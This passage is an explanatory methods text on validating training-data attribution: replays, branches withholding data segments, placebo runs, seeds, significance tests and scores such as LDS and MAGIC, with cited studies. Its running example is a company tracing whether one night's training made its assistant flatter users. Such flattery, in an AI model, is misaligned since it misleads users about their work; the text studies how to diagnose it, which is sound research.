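4. **Plot the effect beside the gap between the controls.** The plot should also mark changes in the learning rate, because they can speed up or slow down the growth of a gap.
5. **Report the whole curve.** If the company reports only the horizon with the largest effect, readers cannot tell whether the effect lasted.

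In a fully deterministic setup, the two control replays are identical, so their gap is always zero even if the result is sensitive to small changes. To test that sensitivity, the company can use the method of Kwok and colleagues and change the weights of one control very slightly at the checkpoint, then train it on all the data. If flattery then differs by 3 points between the two controls at the end of segment 60, a 3-point effect of segment 41 at that horizon is hard to interpret.

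The extra measurements take little extra work, because a branch that runs to the end of segment 60 passes through all the earlier horizons anyway. Testing three runs at five horizons on 500 drafts takes 7,500 replies.

Which part of the curve matters most depends on the claim being tested. The company should look at the earliest reliable measurement to check a score that predicts the effect of one update. It needs the result at the end of segment 60 to decide whether segment 41 explains the assistant's current flattery.

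### What the curve would mean for segment 41

The table gives four invented results. The effect is the control's flattery rate minus the branch's, in percentage points.

| | End of 41 | End of 42 | End of 43 | End of 50 | End of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect fades | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Effect persists | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Effect grows | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
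| Effect reverses | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Gap between two controls | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

If the effect fades, segment 41 made the assistant more flattering for a few days, but later training removed most of the difference. A high attribution score linking the segment to the rise on night 41 could be correct, but the company would still need another explanation for the flattery that users see now. Removing the segment from the training data would probably do little to reduce it.

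An effect that persists supports a claim about the present assistant. The claim is conditional on the recorded later conversations, which neither strengthened nor corrected what the assistant learned from segment 41.

An effect that grows is harder to interpret. Segment 41 may have made the assistant learn more from later praise, in which case the final 6 points come from the segment and the later data together. The company could test this by withholding the praise from the later segments in both runs and checking whether the effect still grows. The effect may also grow because runs generally tend to drift apart. In the table, the effect at the end of segment 60 is nearly four times the gap between the controls, but one pair of controls gives only a rough idea of that drift.

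If the effect reverses, segment 41 first made the assistant more flattering but eventually left it less flattering than it would have been without the segment. A short test would then give the wrong answer about the present assistant. This reversal could happen if the assistant's excessive praise drew complaints on later days, and those complaints had more effect on the version that had learned to flatter.

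Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied a small network that learned the properties of animals and plants. Training on the example "dog" helped the network learn about sparrows while it was still separating animals from plants, but hindered it later, when it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" gave a pattern similar to their influence estimates. They removed the example for the whole of training, so this experiment does not show the later effects of withholding it for a single stretch. They also removed examples for short periods, and the loss changed most when they did so at the estimated peak of an example's influence. The company therefore cannot assume that the conversations in segment 41 would have had the same effect on night 10.

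## Separating the segment's effect from run-to-run variation

Suppose the company trains one control and one branch to the end of segment 60 and finds a gap of 6 percentage points in flattery. If both runs are deterministic, segment 41 caused the gap. But the company still cannot tell whether another shuffle of the later conversations would have given 6 points or none, or whether withholding any other night's data would have changed flattery as much. If the hardware adds noise, two controls might also differ by 6 points, so the gap may not come from segment 41. Comparing one branch with the log has the same problem, because a single difference can't be used to estimate how much results vary by chance.

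### Replicates and placebo branches

The company needs several runs of each type.

| Run | Data withheld | What several runs show |
|---|---|---|
| Control replay | None | How much flattery varies when the data stay the same |
| Branch | Segment 41 | The average effect of the segment, and how much it varies |
| Placebo branch | An equal amount of data that nobody suspects | The effect of withholding that much data of any kind |

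The placebo matters because withholding data has side effects. For each of ten test passages, *LoRIF* removed the 10% of training text that its method ranked as most helpful and retrained the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 7.9 on average. But each run went through its data three times, so a smaller dataset also meant fewer updates, and the paper notes that the comparison with the full-data model includes this effect. Removing a random 10% as a placebo would have shown how much of the rise came from choosing helpful text.

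A placebo branch should withhold data in the same way as the real branch. If the company suspects only 300 conversations from night 41, the placebo branch can withhold 300 others from that night. If it suspects the whole night, the placebo branch can withhold a neighbouring night. Several placebo nights are better than one, because any single night may have an effect of its own.

The placebo nights also allow a simple test. If segment 41 is no different from 19 placebo nights, it has a 5% chance of showing the largest effect of the 20. With only four placebo nights, that chance is 20%, so showing the largest effect would be weak evidence, whatever its size.

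### Example – five seeds

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Runs with the same seed can shuffle their data the same way and make the same random choices. Suppose the company runs a control, a branch and a placebo branch with each of five seeds, and the first seed reproduces the logged order. The table gives invented flattery rates at the end of segment 60.

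| Seed | Control | Without segment 41 | Placebo | Control minus branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.0% | 13.2% | 18.6% | 5.8 |
| 2 | 21.4% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 5.4 |
| 3 | 17.2% | 12.4% | 17.4% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 20.2% | 14.0% | 19.6% | 6.2 |
| 5 | 18.2% | 13.4% | 18.2% | 4.8 |
| Average | 19.2% | 13.8% | 19.0% | 5.4 |

The controls alone range over 4.2 points. If the company ignores the seeds and compares the two averages, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 3.2 to 7.6 points. If it first takes the difference between the two runs that share each seed, the interval narrows to 4.6 to 6.2 points. The placebo lowers flattery by only 0.2 points on average, so the effect is specific to segment 41.

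These 15 runs need 290 nights of training data if the branches skip the withheld night. Stopping the runs at the end of segment 43 would reduce this to 35 nights.

### When pairing helps

Pairing works when a seed pushes the control and the branch in the same direction. If both have a standard deviation of σ between seeds, and their results have a correlation of r, then

standard deviation of the paired difference = σ √(2 (1 − r))

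Let σ be the standard deviation of a single run's result and r the correlation between paired runs. When r is zero, the difference between two paired runs has a standard deviation of 1.41σ, the same as for unpaired runs. When r is 0.9, it falls to 0.45σ. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025), a study of a simulated economy, also reports that pairing reduces variance when the correlation is positive and makes no difference when there is none.

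Pairing also has a drawback when there are very few runs. A paired test with three seeds estimates the spread from three differences instead of six scores, so a difference must be larger relative to that spread to count as significant. Pairing then lowers the smallest significant difference only if r is above about 0.6. The correlation may also fall at longer horizons, as the two runs in a pair drift apart.

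Using the same seed for every run does not remove all of the seed's effect from a comparison between runs. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) reused each seed for every subset of data in an experiment with GPT-2. They explain that a seed can shift the results for all subsets by the same amount, which cancels when the subsets are compared, but it can also affect some subsets more than others, and this difference remains in the comparison.

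*LoRIF* is a good example of a paired design. For each of its 50 seeds, the full-data run and the runs with one example removed shared their initial weights, data order and batches. Removing an example cut its batch from eight examples to seven without moving any others.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose a similar comparison for when only the finished model is available. They train it further with and without an example, subtract one result from the other to remove the effect of further training alone, and average the differences over random data orders. This measures how sensitive the finished model is to the example, which may differ from what the example contributed during the original training.

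### What varying the data order adds

One way the company can change the data order is to shuffle the conversations within each night while keeping the nights in sequence. This shows whether segment 41's effect depends on the order the original shuffle happened to produce. If it does, the effect would be a poor guide to what similar data would do.

The company can also move the whole segment, for example by swapping segments 41 and 50, but the control and the branch must both use the new order. Suppose withholding the segment lowers flattery by 6 points when it falls on night 41 but by only 2 when it falls on night 50. The assistant may have been easier to change through training on night 41, or the learning rate may have been higher. The later position also leaves fewer training steps before the end of segment 60, so the company should also compare the two effects after equal numbers of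 later steps.

Moving conversations makes the test more artificial, because users on night 41 were talking to that night's assistant. The company should therefore report the result from the original order separately from the others.

### Training noise and the effect of single examples

In an early study, *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) compared the effect of removing one training example with the noise of training. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs, removed each training image in turn, and measured the change in loss on every test image. To measure noise, they trained each version ten times and used the last five checkpoints of each run.

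For each pair of a training image and a test image, they calculated a p-value, the chance of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the true average effect were zero. The table gives the average p-value for their two-layer network.

| | Different initial weights | Same initial weights, different batches |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| Photographs | 0.692 | 0.487 |

Noise hid most of the effects, except on digits when the initial weights stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that attribution is reliable only for the few pairs whose effect can be distinguished from the noise. The problem was worse in larger models. On digits with varied batches, the average p-value rose from 0.025 for a two-layer model to 0.370 for a three-layer model and 0.786 for a vision transformer.

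These p-values are more useful for comparing conditions than as exact probabilities. If removal had no effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of about 0.5, so averages of 0.69 and 0.79 suggest the test is too conservative.

Branches have an advantage over this experiment because they all start from the same weights and a segment usually contains far more than one example. But a modern assistant is far larger than these classifiers, so the company has to measure the noise in its own training runs.

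Vary and colleagues trained models on random halves of a dataset and divided the variance between retrainings on the same half by the variance between different halves. This noise-to-signal ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch, but 0.19 for BERT and 0.39 for GPT-2, which both started from pretrained weights. The lower ratios for pretrained models are encouraging for branches, although withholding one night in 60 would probably give a much weaker signal than withholding half the data.

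Noise can also make a good attribution score look bad. When run-to-run variance is 3.43 times the variance caused by the choice of subset, the measured correlation is only about 48% of the true one with one retraining per subset, and about 77% with the average of five. Vary and colleagues show that two retrainings per subset are enough to estimate the noise and correct for it.

### Data that change the spread

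Withholding data can change how much runs vary without changing their average. Suppose four control runs flatter the user in 12%, 13%, 13% and 14% of replies, and four runs without the segment do so in 6%, 7%, 19% and 20%. Both groups average 13%, so comparing averages would show no difference. But training on the segment apparently kept the assistant's rate of flattery from moving far in either direction.

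*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as a change in the distribution of results across training runs. This change can be measured by the difference in average, the difference in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution must move to match the other. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain.

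### The family-deletion experiment

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee and colleagues used random removal as a placebo. Their main model had 152 million parameters and trained from scratch on 3 billion tokens, half of them web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats, which they call families:

- worked examples, which set out a problem and solve it step by step
- primitive facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176, which never chain two operations
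- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in English
- code traces, which write the steps as lines of a program.

The test had 200 problems that required addition and then multiplication, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. The training data included multiplication followed by addition but never this order. The model in the complete run eventually solved all 200.

For the deletion experiment, Lee and colleagues ran 18 continuations from the first checkpoint at which the model solved any of the 200 problems (it solved 17). They used three seeds for each of six conditions. For each run, they removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks of text and trained on the other 22,400 eight times, so all the runs took the same number of steps.

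| Removed | Problems solved | Average | Difference from random removal | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random blocks | 143, 146, 155 | 148.0 | | |
| Worked examples | 0, 0, 0 | 0.0 | −148.0 | Below 0.0001 |
| Primitive facts | 119, 126, 133 | 126.0 | −22.0 | 0.015 |
| Verbal procedures | 142, 143, 146 | 143.7 | −4.3 | 0.318 |
| Code traces | 137, 139, 141 | 139.0 | −9.0 | 0.076 |
| A quarter of the web text | 161, 163, 165 | 163.0 | +15.0 | 0.017 |

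The p-values come from t-tests, which divide the difference between two averages by the size of difference that chance would typically produce. For primitive facts, the squared distances of the three scores from their average add up to 98. For random removal, they add up to 78. The test is then

pooled variance = (98 + 78) / 4 = 44

standard error = √(44 × (1/3 + 1/3)) ≈ 5.4

t = 22 / 5.4 ≈ 4.1

With three runs in each condition, t must exceed 2.78 to be significant at the 5% level. A t of 4.1 gives the published p-value of 0.015.

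This test treats the runs as unpaired. The scores in every row are in ascending order, so they are probably sorted, and the table does not show which scores share a seed. For primitive facts, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.003 if the scores lined up by seed as listed, but 0.10 if the order of one row were reversed.

### How small an effect three runs can detect

The random-removal scores have a standard deviation of 6.2 problems. If both conditions vary by this amount, the smallest significant difference with three runs each is

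2.78 × 6.2 × √(2/3) ≈ 14 problems

The 14-problem threshold is 7% of the test. If the true effect were exactly 14 problems, about half of such experiments would miss it. The effect would have to be about 19 problems for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Adding more runs lowers the threshold slowly.

| Runs per condition | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| 3 | 14 problems |
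| 5 | 9 problems |
| 10 | 6 problems |
| 20 | 4 problems |

The 95% interval for the verbal procedures result runs from a gain of 6 problems to a loss of 15, so the result does not show that they are useless. The threshold is also uncertain, because three scores give only a rough estimate of spread. The 95% interval for the standard deviation of 6.2 runs from about 3 to 39.

The company should do the same calculation with the spread of its own control runs before it starts. If three runs can detect only a 7-point change in flattery and the company wants to detect a 2-point change, it needs more runs or a more sensitive measure.

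### How removal changed the mixture

Every condition removed the same number of blocks but left a different mixture. The table shows the remaining blocks, with averages for random removal.

| Removed | Web text | The family in question | Other three families | Arithmetic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random blocks | 11,200 | 2,800 | 8,400 | 50% |
| One arithmetic family | 12,800 | 0 | 9,600 | 42.9% |
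| A quarter of the web text | 9,600 | 3,200 | 9,600 | 57.1% |

Lee and colleagues warn that the 15-problem gain when some of the web text was removed may come from the extra arithmetic. The same problem weakens the comparisons between removing each arithmetic family and removing random data, because the models trained without an arithmetic family saw less arithmetic than the control. That lower share of arithmetic could have caused part of the 22-problem loss without primitive facts, and perhaps all of the smaller losses without code traces or verbal procedures.

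This objection doesn't undermine the result for worked examples, because the other three family conditions had the same 42.9% share and still solved at least 119 problems in every run. The equal share also makes comparisons among the four families fair in this respect. Models without primitive facts solved 13 fewer problems than models without code traces and about 18 fewer than models without verbal procedures. The same t-test gives p-values of 0.036 and 0.014 for these differences, not corrected for choosing these comparisons after seeing the results.

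A simple adjustment for the share would not be reliable. Random removal takes half its blocks from web text and an eighth from each family, so if the effects of removing blocks added up, half of the web difference plus an eighth of each family difference would total zero. The total is about −15 problems, mainly because losing all the worked examples was so damaging.

The researchers could use matched replacement to keep the mixture the same as the control's. After removing a family, they would add 1,600 new blocks from the other three families and drop 1,600 blocks of web text, which would match the control's total and its 50% share of arithmetic. Alternatively, they could add a second placebo that removes 3,200 random blocks from the arithmetic half only. This would take less compute because it needs just three more runs. To test the web text, they could replace it with other text that contains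 no arithmetic.

Two smaller experiments in the same paper avoid the problem, because by that stage the models trained only on arithmetic. These models had 86 million parameters and were first trained on either web text or code. Compared with removing random data, removing primitive facts led them to solve 16.5 and 7 fewer problems, while removing verbal procedures led them to solve 11 and 10 more. With two seeds per condition, this is weak evidence, but it supports the view that primitive facts matter for more than their share of the mixture.

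### More runs or more test questions

Adding test questions reduces only the sampling variance, so it cannot replace more training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) first compared training recipes without checking whether the same recipe would give the same score twice, then repeated one recipe with different seeds. The variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance.

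*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in simulated grid worlds, separates these sources further into differences between training seeds, maps that are hard for every agent, maps that suit some seeds better than others, and chance in repeated attempts. Every version of the assistant may praise certain drafts, just as some maps are hard for every agent. This shared effect cancels when the company compares two versions on the same drafts. Collecting more replies to each draft reduces only the chance variation in individual replies.

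The study also fixed its 30 seeds in a written plan before any run started. This prevents researchers from adding seeds until a result looks significant, or dropping seeds that weaken the result.

If the company cannot afford repeated runs, it can estimate noise from how much flattery varies between neighbouring checkpoints of one run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the last few checkpoints for this. But those checkpoints share nearly all their history, so they may vary less than separate runs. In a continually trained assistant, some of the variation may also be a real effect of each night's data.

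### Choosing what to measure

A pass/fail measure can miss real changes. Suppose the assistant can give either a flattering or a candid reply to a draft, and always gives the more likely one. If withholding segment 41 lowers the probability of the flattering reply from 45% to 30%, the assistant gives the candid reply in both cases, so the flattery count does not change. A continuous measure would record the drop in the log-odds of flattery from −0.20 to −0.85. The company could compare the log-probabilities that the assistant assigns to a flattering and a candid reply for each draft.

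Lee and colleagues found that removing blocks measurably changed the loss even while the model solved none of the 200 problems. But a change in loss may never lead to a change in behaviour. If the claim is about flattering replies, their rate should remain the main outcome, with log-probabilities as a more sensitive addition.

An effect can shrink in absolute terms while growing relative to the loss. As the 152-million-parameter model learned arithmetic, the typical effect of removing 1% of blocks fell by a factor of 44, but the loss fell by a factor of about 600, so the effect grew from 0.08% to 1.1% of the remaining loss. The company should decide in advance whether to report absolute or relative changes.

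A test can also measure the wrong skill. Worked examples were the only family in the same format as the test, so the score of zero without them may be partly due to the unfamiliar format. Models that did well in the trained format scored zero when asked for the answer alone, because they kept writing out the steps.

### Testing many segments or behaviours

The more comparisons the company makes, the more likely it is to find a large difference by chance. If it tests all 60 segments at the 5% level and none has an effect, it should expect about three false positives. Testing five behaviours at five horizons for each segment would raise the expected number to 75.

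The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so the limit for the five comparisons in the deletion experiment is 1%. The p-value for worked examples is well below this limit, but those for primitive facts (0.015) and web text (0.017) are above it. All five comparisons also use the same three random-removal runs as the control, so if those runs performed unusually well, every family would look more important.

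The result depends on how the test estimates the spread. If we assume that run-to-run variation is the same in every condition except the one without worked examples, we can estimate the spread from 15 runs instead of six. Primitive facts and web text then pass the 1% limit, and the p-value for code traces falls to about 0.03. Both calculations are defensible, so researchers should choose one before they see the scores.

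Correcting for 60 segments would raise the smallest significant difference from 14 problems to about 46, given three runs per condition and the spread seen under random removal. The company can avoid most of this increase by using the attribution scores to choose one segment before it trains any branches. If it searches for the segment with the largest measured effect, it should repeat that comparison with new seeds, because the largest of many measured effects is usually an overestimate.

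## Scoring an attribution method against branches

Training a branch without segment 41 tests only one score, which an attribution method could have got right by luck. Before the company uses the method on other nights, it should test many scores. The usual way is to withhold many random subsets of the data, one subset per branch, and see how well the scores predict which branches change most.

### The procedure

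1. **Choose a window and a measurement.** A window is a stretch of training that starts from a saved checkpoint. The company could use night 41 as its window and measure the log-odds of flattery at the end of that night.
2. **Score everything in the window.** The method gives each conversation a score, which is positive if learning from that conversation raised flattery.
3. **Draw random subsets of equal size.** Each could contain 1% of the conversations. The scores must not influence the draw.
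4. **Run one branch per subset.** Mask the subset in its original batches, and keep the starting state, the data order and the settings the same.
5. **Predict each change.** Add up the scores of the withheld conversations and reverse the sign, because withholding data that raised flattery should lower it.
6. **Compare predictions with measurements.** Measure how far each branch differs from the control replay, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and the measured changes.

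This correlation is the linear datamodeling score (LDS) that Liu and colleagues calculated for their simulated robots.

### Example – four subsets

Suppose 10,000 conversations went into training on night 41, and the company withholds four subsets of 100. The table shows the change in the log-odds of flattery when the company withholds each subset.

| Subset withheld | Predicted change | Rank | Measured change | Rank |
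|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.08 | 1 | −0.05 | 1 |
| B | −0.03 | 2 | 0.01 | 3 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | −0.02 | 2 |
| D | 0.06 | 4 | 0.04 | 4 |

When there are no ties, the formula for n subsets is

LDS = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n (n² − 1))

Subsets B and C each differ by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2, and the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

This is weak evidence, because 4 of the 24 possible orders would give an LDS of at least 0.8. A method that guessed would score that well 17% of the time. With 48 subsets, even an LDS of 0.3 would be unlikely to come from guessing.

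### How MAGIC calculates its scores

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, gives every training item a weight of 1 in the loss. An item's score is the rate at which the final measurement changes when that weight changes slightly. Most earlier methods approximate this rate, while MAGIC calculates it exactly by working backwards through the updates that the run actually made:

1. At the end of training, calculate how the measurement would respond to a small change in the final weights.
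2. Reload the state and the batch from before the last update. Use the chain rule to calculate how the measurement would respond to a small change in that earlier state, including the optimizer's memory.
3. Calculate how each item in the batch affected that update, and multiply this by the response of the measurement. The result is the item's score for that step.
4. Repeat for every earlier step, and add up the scores of items that the run used more than once.

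The earlier example with one weight and three steps shows the calculation. The weight θ started at 2 with a velocity v of 1, trained on targets of 3, 1 and 1, and ended at 1.7434. Here the measurement is simply the final θ. Let a be the change in the final θ per unit of change in θ after a given step, and b the change per unit of change in v. Going back one step gives

earlier a = 0.9 a + b

earlier b = 0.9 b − 0.09 a

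score of a step = gradient × (b − 0.1 a)

| Step | Gradient | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.918 | 1 | 0 | −0.092 |
| 2 | 1.010 | 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.182 |
| 1 | −1.000 | 0.72 | −0.162 | 0.234 |

The score of step 1 exactly matches the effect measured in the zero-gradient branch, but adding scores doesn't give the effect of removing several steps. Steps 1 and 2 have a combined score of 0.052, while zeroing both gradients changes the final θ by 0.070. This is because θ is lower at the start of step 2 when step 1 is removed, which makes the gradient there 0.91 instead of 1.01. In a neural network, even the effect of removing a single item can differ from its score, because the measurement doesn't change linearly as the item's weight in training falls from 1 to 0.

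The method also needs training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an item's weight must not make its score jump. Ordinary AdamW can fail this requirement because the slope of √s grows without limit as s approaches zero. A common remedy is to add a small constant to s inside the square root. In an 86-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues got unusable scores without the constant and an LDS of 0.96 with a constant of 0.000001. Constants of 0.0001 or more stopped the model from learning arithmetic. If the company's optimizer has no such constant, adding one changes the run slightly, so the company should check that a control replay with the constant still follows the log.

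Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random 1% subsets of the training data. For a small image classifier, the LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. These tests covered complete training runs, but the classifier takes only a few minutes to train.

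### Four short windows

Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC from four checkpoints in the training of their 152-million-parameter arithmetic model, ranging from before the model could solve any of the 200 test problems to when it could solve most of them. From each checkpoint, they trained for another 100 steps on 25,600 blocks of text, using every block twice. They repeated each of these runs 48 times, withholding a different random 1% of the blocks (256) each time, and measured the loss on eight test problems, or queries.

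| Window | Starting step | Problems solved at the start | Median LDS over the queries | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 1,510 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Skill appearing | 2,114 | 17 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| Skill forming | 2,718 | 89 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| Skill present | 4,530 | 174 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

These results are very good for short windows. With 48 subsets, the 95% interval around an LDS of 0.863 runs from about 0.77 to 0.92, so chance in drawing the subsets cannot explain why the second window did worse. But the lower score does not seem specific to one stage of learning. In the 86-million-parameter model, the weakest window was the one before the skill, at 0.61, and the scores failed for two of its eight queries.

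The table's 32 combinations of window and query are not fully independent, because all eight queries in a window use the same 48 branches and all four windows come from one training run. But windows from other 152-million-parameter models, which first trained on web text alone, gave similar results of 0.990 to 0.994.

Gradient-dot scored much worse than MAGIC on the same branches. It takes the dot product of a training block's gradient and the gradient of the test loss, both computed at the window's starting checkpoint, so it ignores how later updates change the block's effect. Its LDS was 0.08, −0.08, 0.10 and −0.04 for four windows of the smaller model, and 0.21 and 0.13 for two windows of the larger one. MAGIC's LDS was between 0.57 and 0.99 on these windows.

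Without the branches, gradient-dot's results could have looked convincing, because it ranked arithmetic among the most helpful data and web text among the most harmful, as one might expect for an arithmetic test. A company could make the same mistake with flattery if it accepted scores because they matched its expectations.

The comparison does not show that a method has to follow every update to work. Lee and colleagues also planned to test SOURCE and TrackStar, two stronger methods that use checkpoints, but SOURCE exceeded a 24-hour limit and they set up TrackStar incorrectly.

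### Why scores for the full run failed

Lee and colleagues first tried to score all 30,518 steps of an 86-million-parameter run. As MAGIC worked backwards, the response of the final loss to a change in the state grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, this multiplies it by

1.004^30,518 ≈ 8 × 10^52, or 1.005^30,518 ≈ 10^66

The usual 32-bit format can hold numbers up to about 3.4 × 10^38. If the response starts at 1, it passes this limit after about 17,800 to 22,200 steps, so MAGIC cannot score the first 27% to 42% of the run. In the actual run, 44.7% of the scores were not finite.

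A number format with a larger range would not have solved the problem, because some of the scores that did fit were as large as 5.5 × 10^30, and no block of text can change a model's loss by that much. The derivative may be correct for an extremely small change in the block's weight, but it doesn't predict what happens when the block is missing.

Clipping the response (shrinking it whenever it became too large) prevented the overflow and kept all the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Clipping may have damaged the ranking. It shrinks the scores of all earlier steps but not those of later ones, so scores for blocks from different parts of the run are no longer on the same scale.

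These two results are much less certain than those for the short windows, because each used only 12 subsets. The 95% interval around 0.217 runs from about −0.4 to 0.7. We can rule out the near-perfect agreement we saw in the short windows, but the clipped scores could still be moderately useful.

### Window length and batch size

At the same growth rate, the response would grow only 5 to 7 times larger over 400 steps, so overflow is not a risk. The scores can still fail because the straight-line approximation becomes inaccurate, as Schioppa and colleagues found for older influence scores. For the 86-million-parameter model with 256 blocks per step, LDS was 0.57 to 0.94 at 100 steps, 0.28 at 200 and −0.08 at 400.

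It is tempting to conclude that 100 steps is the limit, but the wider set of experiments does not separate the number of steps from the batch size. The number of steps in a window is

steps = blocks × passes through the data / blocks per step

For a fixed amount of training, a larger batch means fewer steps. Each window in the next table processes 12,800 blocks in total, counting repeats. Dividing that total by the batch size gives the number of steps, which is 200 for the smallest batch.

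| Blocks per step | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.854 |
| 64 | 200 | 0.08 |

The first window could have done best because of its large batches or because it was short. The results at 256 blocks per step do not settle this, because the longer windows also trained on more data in total.

Batch size made no consistent difference between windows of equal length. At 100 steps, batches of 128 gave 0.854, within the range for batches of 256. At 200 steps, both sizes gave poor results. This suggests that length matters more, but most settings have only one window. Lee and colleagues decline to name either as the main factor. They did not run the most useful comparison for this model, 100 steps with batches of 512.

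### New continuations instead of the logged one

Although the four windows of the larger model started from real checkpoints, they did not repeat the training that followed those checkpoints.

| | Base run | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Data after the checkpoint | The next blocks in its shuffled order | Blocks that the base run had not yet reached |
| Passes through the data | One | Two |
| Blocks per step | 64 | 512 |
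| Learning rate | Falls in a straight line from 0.0003 | 0.0002 after a short warm-up |

Lee and colleagues therefore validated the scores for new continuations from saved checkpoints. Each window trained on as many blocks as the base run would have used in 800 steps, but in 100 larger steps. The results don't show that MAGIC could have scored those 800 steps equally well. The only window in the table above with the base run's batch size had an LDS of 0.08.

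The company wants to explain what its deployed assistant learned on night 41, so it should score the recorded batches with the recorded learning rates and withhold the subsets from those same batches. If it instead uses a more convenient continuation with larger batches, a high LDS would apply only to that continuation.

### Errors in the scores of single examples

Deng and colleagues removed single training examples and divided the errors of trajectory-based scores into three levels:

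- **Configuration.** The formula does not match the training, for example because it assumes a different optimizer.
- **Algorithm.** The formula matches the training but uses approximations, such as treating the effect of a removal as a straight line.
- **System.** Rounding and hardware nondeterminism change the results. Branches have this error too.

The largest configuration error came from applying formulas that assume SGD to models trained with AdamW. Deng and colleagues therefore derived a new formula, AdamW-influence, that also tracks the changes in AdamW's two averages. They compared it with the older formula, SGD-influence, on these models. The table gives the rank correlation between each formula's scores and the measured effects of removing single examples.

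| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The new formula, AdamW-influence, can score lower than SGD-influence. On a small digit classifier trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, it scored only 0.047, compared with 0.707 for SGD-influence. A tester should therefore check that the formula matches the optimizer before using compute on branches.

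Once the optimizer matches, most of the remaining error in the digit classifier comes from the straight-line approximation. Every update adds a little error, and larger updates add more. In the GPT-2 experiments, doubling the data also doubled the run from 48 to 96 steps. This cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 0.00001. The company's scores may therefore stay accurate for longer if its nightly updates use a low learning rate, but each update would then change the assistant less.

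The results for Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, are less encouraging. It was trained for only 64 steps, and the correlation was 0.276 at the highest learning rate. To fit the calculation into memory, the researchers followed only ten random selections of 256 weights, which may account for some of the error. The measured effects are also fairly rough because they come from only 50 removed examples.

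Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error of each score without retraining. For digit classifiers, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error in the predicted weights. If the formula works as well for language models, the company could use it to decide which scores most need checking against a branch.

### Why these correlations are not comparable with LDS

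We can't conclude from 0.842 and 0.991 that AdamW-influence is less accurate than MAGIC, because the two experiments used different models and data and tested different kinds of removal. Deng and colleagues removed one example from one update and ranked 50 or 200 such removals. The arithmetic experiment withheld a group of 256 blocks from every step that used them and ranked 48 such groups.

Suppose that 1% of the items in a window each change the loss by 10 units, up or down, and the other 99% each change it by 0.1. A method scores the important items correctly and gives the rest small random scores. Its rank correlation with the true effects of single items is only about 0.03, because nearly all the ranks are random. But when the tester withholds hundreds of items at once, the few important ones cause almost all of the change in loss, so the LDS is close to 1.

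Noise also affects the two tests differently. If items have independent effects, the typical effect of withholding 256 of them is about 16 times that of withholding one, while the hardware noise stays about the same. A method can therefore look worse on single items because the measurements are noisier relative to the effect. However, interactions between withheld items can lower the LDS, and single removals avoid them.

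The company should choose the test that matches its planned use. If it wants to find individual conversations for staff to read, it needs scores that rank single items correctly. If it wants to filter out large groups, accuracy on groups matters more.

### Checking the scores of whole stages

Zhang and colleagues checked their scores against the retraining runs that left out one whole stage. They correlated the predicted and measured changes in log-likelihood across many test examples. On handwritten digits, the correlation averaged 0.946, slightly above the 0.942 of DVEmb, an earlier method that assumes plain SGD. On faces, online comments and chest X-rays, their method beat DVEmb in eight of nine stages. The biggest improvement was in the last stage of training on faces, where their method scored 0.84 and DVEmb scored 0.42.

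These correlations measure how well a score predicts which test examples change most when a known stage is missing, but not how well the method identifies which stage matters most. If a method overestimated the effect of segment 41 by the same amount on all 500 drafts, the correlation across drafts could still be perfect, but the company might wrongly blame segment 41 instead of segment 17.

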